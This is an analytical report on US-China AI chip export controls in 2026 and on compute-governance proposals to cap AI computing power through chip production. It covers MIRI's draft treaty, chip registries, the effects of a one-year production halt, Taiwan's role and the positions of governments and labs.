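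So for 2026 the opponents' argument is stronger, and the computing power at stake was large relative to China's own output. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 production equals about 880,000 H100s. Commerce licensed almost exactly that many chips, so if all of them had arrived, China would have gained about as much new computing power as Huawei supplied in the year. Beijing's limits kept most of them out.

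Nvidia's argument may hold for one Huawei product, the Ascend 950PR. Demand may limit output of this chip, which needs no HBM, and cheap Nvidia graphics cards can also do some of its work running finished models. Three million RTX Pro 5500s could therefore take orders from Huawei, even if the more powerful H200 takes none. Beijing's preference for using domestic chips to run models protects Huawei in this part of the market.

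Beijing's behaviour partly supports each side. Chinese officials restricted chip imports while their own technology companies were short of chips, so they seem to share Huang's view that imports could hurt Chinese chipmakers. But the United States can't take customers from Huawei by offering chips that Beijing turns away. By January 2026 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

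### Software and investment over a longer period

The case for sales is better over several years. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that has built its tools on it must rewrite and retest much of its code to move to Huawei's Ascend chips. After that, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, so each year without Nvidia chips could turn some Chinese buyers into lasting Huawei customers. Global Times (2026) writes that Chinese companies are already adapting their models to domestic processors, and that growing demand gives chipmakers profits to spend on research. As a state newspaper, it has an interest in persuading Americans that export controls fail, but Huang fears the same process.

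A few tens of thousands of H200s are too few to stop this. Chinese developers have other ways of staying on CUDA. They rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* cites a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on banned Blackwells. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China". If he is right, the rule will do more than the end of H200 sales to push Chinese companies towards Huawei's software, and will leave them with less computing power in the meantime.

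Chinese chipmakers' investment depends on what they expect to sell when new fabs open. SMIC's co-chief executive expects computing chips to stay scarce after mid-2028. If SMIC believed Chinese companies would be able to buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted by then, it might build less capacity for advanced chips now. But imports have been too unreliable for Chinese planners to cancel a fab because of them. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington stopped H20 sales and then allowed them, Beijing blocked them, Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing let in a small fraction, and Nvidia stopped shipping.

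The Chinese government also subsidises chip capacity for reasons other than profit. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by Ma, said the shift to domestic chips would continue whether Washington tightened or eased its controls. His view matches the official line, but it is also consistent with how Beijing treated the H20 and the H200.

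## Proposals to limit AI computing power through chip production

The January rule on H200 sales made foundry capacity a condition of an export licence. Some researchers want governments to go further and use chip factories to track, slow or cap the growth of AI computing power everywhere. They call the general approach compute governance, meaning policy that steers AI through the chips it runs on. It relies on there being only a few chipmakers that nobody can copy quickly, which is also why chips are in short supply.

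### The argument from a concentrated supply chain

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave an early and detailed statement of the argument. Its 19 authors came from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. The paper starts from the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, so a government has little chance of keeping them from a determined developer. Chips are physical objects, and large AI projects need thousands of them.

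Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips a workable point of control. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver them. Their performance is easy to measure and report. The supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms in chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication.

The paper lists twelve ways to use these properties, including an international registry of AI chips and changes to the overall pace of AI progress. It recommends none of them, and its authors disagreed about which were desirable.

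A cap on HBM or packaging would affect almost only accelerators, while a cap on advanced wafers would also affect phones and PCs. But packaging is the easiest step to copy, because its tools can be delivered in months. Huawei's 950PR also runs AI models without HBM, and Nvidia's graphics cards do so without HBM or CoWoS. A government that controlled only one step would miss some chips.

### Three proposals to count chips

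The most detailed recent plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. The treaty's chip rules are meant to make that ban enforceable.

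The proposal measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites and register the type, number and location of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip. A new international technical body would check compliance, under a council whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

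Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factory and cover HBM, processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap the world's annual output at a level that allows for replacing ageing chips and modest expansion. The draft leaves the list of plants to an annex. For late 2026, the list would look roughly like this.

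| Step | Plants to monitor |
|---|---|
| Processor dies | TSMC's 3 to 5 nm fabs in Taiwan and Arizona; SMIC's advanced lines and Huawei's own fabs in China; Samsung's and Intel's newest fabs as AI orders arrive |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT and XMC in China |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel; packagers in China |
| EUV machines | ASML |

Scher and colleagues wrote that most AI chips came from two or three plants running TSMC's 5 nm generation. More plants make them now because accelerators have moved to N3, but there are still few enough to inspect.

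*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter scheme, the Secure Chips Agreement. In its first phase, chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a state-of-the-art AI chip to a registry. Each chip could carry a unique digital or physical identifier, added during production. Later phases would require security features on the chips and a documented chain of custody with random audits. The scheme sets no cap on output, but members would promise not to use the chips for excessively risky training runs.

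*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods that either scheme could use. Inspections, cameras and staff interviews would establish whether a fab has the capacity it claims and whether it is making anything undeclared. Firms would document each component as it moved along the supply chain, and auditors would check inventories.

Inspectors would have to count dies after testing, as well as wafers, and watch the fab destroy the rejects, because yield is uncertain. If a fab started 10,000 wafers a month with 63 large AI dies on each, and reported a yield of 44% when the true yield was 50%, it would have about 38,000 undeclared working dies a month. The MIRI draft treats defective chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, but it would need to extend this rule to bare dies. Counting HBM stacks would give a second check, because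 each accelerator uses a known number of them and a hidden die of this type is useless without them.

### What a one-year halt would change

If the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor $g$ each year, a year ago it was $1/g$ of its present size. The share built in the last twelve months is therefore

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{g}$$

which is two thirds when $g = 3$.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before, which means they sold about 13 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, chipmakers would sell 33 million in 2026 and the stock would reach 53 million. The stock's yearly growth factor $g$ would then be about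 2.7, and 62% of the stock would be less than a year old. This share is not very sensitive to the growth estimate. It is 60% at $g = 2.5$ and 70% at $g = 3.3$, an earlier Epoch AI figure for yearly growth since 2022.

The table shows what would happen if sales of new AI chips stopped for all of 2027. The assumption that sales would otherwise keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year is an illustration, not a forecast. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of the year.

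| | No halt | Halt, but fab building continues | Halt, and fab building stops too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 | 53 | 53 |
| 2028 | 345 | 262 | 137 |
| 2029 | 866 | 783 | 345 |

At the end of the halt, the world would have 39% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If companies kept building fabs and installing tools during the halt, chip output would resume at the level it would have reached anyway, and by the end of 2029 computing power would be only 10% lower than without the halt. If construction stopped as well, computing power would stay a year behind. A lasting delay therefore requires control over new factory capacity as well as sales.

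The middle column is somewhat too optimistic for the chipmakers, because idle lines don't produce the wafers engineers need to raise yields, and the tools keep depreciating. At 2026 volumes, AI chips use roughly 640,000 N3 wafers a year. Leaving those slots empty for a year would therefore cost about $5 billion in tools, at the $8,300 a wafer assumed earlier. Even a temporary halt could slow construction, since a foundry that expected another one would probably order fewer tools.

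The effect of a halt also depends on where in the supply chain it applies. If fabs stopped starting AI wafers on 1 January, wafers already in production would keep coming out for three to five months, and accelerators would ship for about four months after that. Data centres would then take up to another quarter to install them. A ban on wafer starts would therefore barely reduce the computing power in operation until near the end of the year. Stopping packaging would take effect sooner but leave a stock of finished dies that would need guarding.

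A halt to chip production would not directly limit any one developer, because a developer could still rent more of the chips already in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they still had that share when a halt began, they could quadruple their computing power in a year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, by renting enough to raise their share to 60% to 80% of the existing stock. Outbidding everyone else would be very expensive, and cloud companies might refuse to rent them that much.

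A cap on chip output would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it. If fabs were limited in 2027 to their 2026 output, the stock of AI chips would still grow by 62%. A long halt in production would be much harsher than a short one, because chips wear out or become too expensive to run. If each chip lasted exactly five years and none were made from 2027, the stock would shrink by about an eighth by the end of 2029 and by more than a third by the end of 2030, and the rest would be gone by the end of 2031.

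### How long a separate supply would take

A production limit also needs to work even if some countries refuse to join or later withdraw. Scher and colleagues think that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The lead times in the earlier cases suggest that the rebuilding time would vary greatly with the country's starting point.

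| Starting point | Likely time to AI chips in volume |
|---|---|
| Has a working fab on its territory and takes it over | Months, for as long as parts and packaging last |
| Has an experienced foundry and can buy tools | Four to six years |
| Can buy tools but has no process of its own | Six years or more, judging by Rapidus's plans |
| Has no EUV machines and must develop them | Well over a decade from nothing; early 2030s for China, which has a prototype |

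The four-to-six-year figure is TSMC's own time for building a fab and ramping up production. Any of these estimates could be longer, because a country would also need memory and packaging.

Production far below commercial volume could still threaten an agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, a hundred times their limit. At a poor defect density of 0.5 per square centimetre, with spare units on each die, a wafer gives about eight usable dies. The cluster would therefore need 1,250 wafers, which a pilot line making about 100 a month could produce in about a year. It would also need 50,000 to 60,000 HBM stacks, which would be harder for a newcomer to obtain. Long production ramps are therefore better protection against a rival industry than against a single secret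 project, although that project would still need a working process.

China is already in this position without building anything new, since Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would fill 88 such clusters. An agreement based on chip production could not work unless it covered Chinese plants, which is one reason MIRI's draft makes China a founding member with a veto.

### Old chips and better algorithms

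One objection to controls on factories is that they come too late for the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold. Scher and colleagues reject the common argument that controlling new production is enough because it will quickly outnumber the old stock. They argue that the risk depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the total, so their draft requires countries to find the existing chips. They think intelligence agencies could locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100, though their own threshold is 16.

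Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over most of it, which would help them enforce a limit, but smuggling would make this harder. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips, which is about 75,000 chips if each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000. The export controls of those years had no registry that tracked each chip from the factory, so the gap shows both that a registry is needed and that enforcement is difficult.

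Better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Combined with a 2.5-fold annual increase in chips, that multiplies effective computing power by 7.5 a year, or 2.9 doublings. If the number of chips stopped growing, effective computing power would still triple each year, or 1.6 doublings, so progress on this crude measure would continue at a little over half its normal speed. It would probably slow further, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

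A fixed limit on computing power protects less as algorithms improve. To keep the same protection, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Improvements also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

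They would therefore restrict research as well, including work on better chips and on how to make them. This would affect far more than AI, because accelerators and phone chips are made with the same processes. TSMC is developing A14 for both, so a strict ban on advances in making AI-relevant chips could stop it for both. They argue that monitoring AI chips would have little effect on other products, since inspectors can tell an accelerator from a phone chip, but this applies to finished chips, not to research on the processes. The draft would let its technical body allow some research under supervision, and the body's decisions would matter a great deal to TSMC's customers.

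### Taiwan and the spread of new fabs

Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Most of its fabs and packaging are in Taiwan. By one estimate, TSMC will have about four-fifths of the world's CoWoS-type packaging capacity at the end of 2026, and ASE, a large rival, is also Taiwanese. A blockade, war or severe earthquake could therefore halt production without any agreement, and nobody could end the halt on schedule. TSMC's first Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but the company does not yet have a packaging plant there. Replacing the lost fabs elsewhere would take four to six years, during which the world would have to rely mainly on chips already installed.

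The concentration of chip production in Taiwan also complicates a treaty, because China claims the island and few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear policy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

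Under the draft chip agreement, any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment between members would need the consent of the whole council. China could therefore block ASML's deliveries to TSMC in Taiwan, and the United States could block deliveries to SMIC. TSMC would also have to open its fabs to a body that China helps direct, though TSMC has been unwilling even to run its process in a building controlled by Elon Musk. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial secrets among the main risks of compute governance.

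Governments are already reducing their dependence on Taiwan by subsidising new fabs in the United States and Japan. Each new site reduces the damage an accidental halt in production would do. It also makes a deliberate halt harder to organise, because another government gains a fab it will not want to close. In November 2026 the United States and its partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, that aims to protect production rather than limit it. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that the signatories will share information on where supply needs to diversify, and will strengthen safeguards against illicit transfers.

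Supporters of production controls can answer that the number of companies is hardly growing. Every new leading-edge fab outside China needs ASML's EUV machines, so a short register of those machines would show where most new capacity could appear. But Chinese capacity is growing without them, and controls have encouraged that growth. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, as the foreign share falls from 34% in 2025 to 21%. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls give countries a reason to decouple.

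### Who would divide a limited supply

TSMC already decides every quarter which designers get scarce wafers, and no public body reviews its choices. This supports proposals to limit computing power through chip production, because it shows that rationing at the factory is possible. It also shows how much power the rationing body would hold, since a customer's rivals may lose a year if TSMC favours that customer.

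A legal cap on accelerators would increase this power by making every chip more valuable, while a registry would only make it visible. A cap could give TSMC and Nvidia margins like those memory makers have earned during the memory shortage, without the threat of new competitors. MIRI's draft has no rule for dividing a cap among manufacturers or buyers, so its council would have to choose, and some of TSMC's discretion would pass to the US and Chinese governments. Sastry and colleagues name concentration of power as a risk and recommend procedural safeguards, periodic reviews, and limits only on industrial-scale computing. These measures would help, but companies would still fight hard over the first allocation.

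### Governments and laboratories in late 2026

No government had adopted a cap on chip production by early December 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and proposed starting with transparency measures.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down, or "pace the frontier". The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it. To keep the lead of democracies as large as possible, Amodei also called for tighter export controls, which would limit who gets chips but not how many the fabs make.

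The supporters were also trying to get more chips. Anthropic had agreed in April to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and Musk was building Terafab. Their endorsements had not yet reduced anyone's orders. This is compatible with wanting a common limit, since a company that stopped buying while others continued would lose its place in TSMC's queue.

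China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, and Trump wrote that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, they agreed to a dialogue on AI risks, but the US trade representative said his side had excluded national security export controls from discussion. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

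The US rule of 16 November on overseas data centres is the closest to the proposals because its licence requirement is based on computing power. Voice of America's Ukrainian service reports that the requirement for Chinese customers starts at capacity equal to roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips. That is at least 20 times MIRI's threshold. The rule also requires data centres, chipmakers and exporters to check their customers more closely.

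Early reports suggest that limits on access can delay new models. According to the Ukrainian news site Fraza, Reuters' sources said the rule could push the release of GLM-5.5, the Chinese company Z.AI's next main model, from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model's training was already running late, so the rule may explain only part of the delay. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign data centres.
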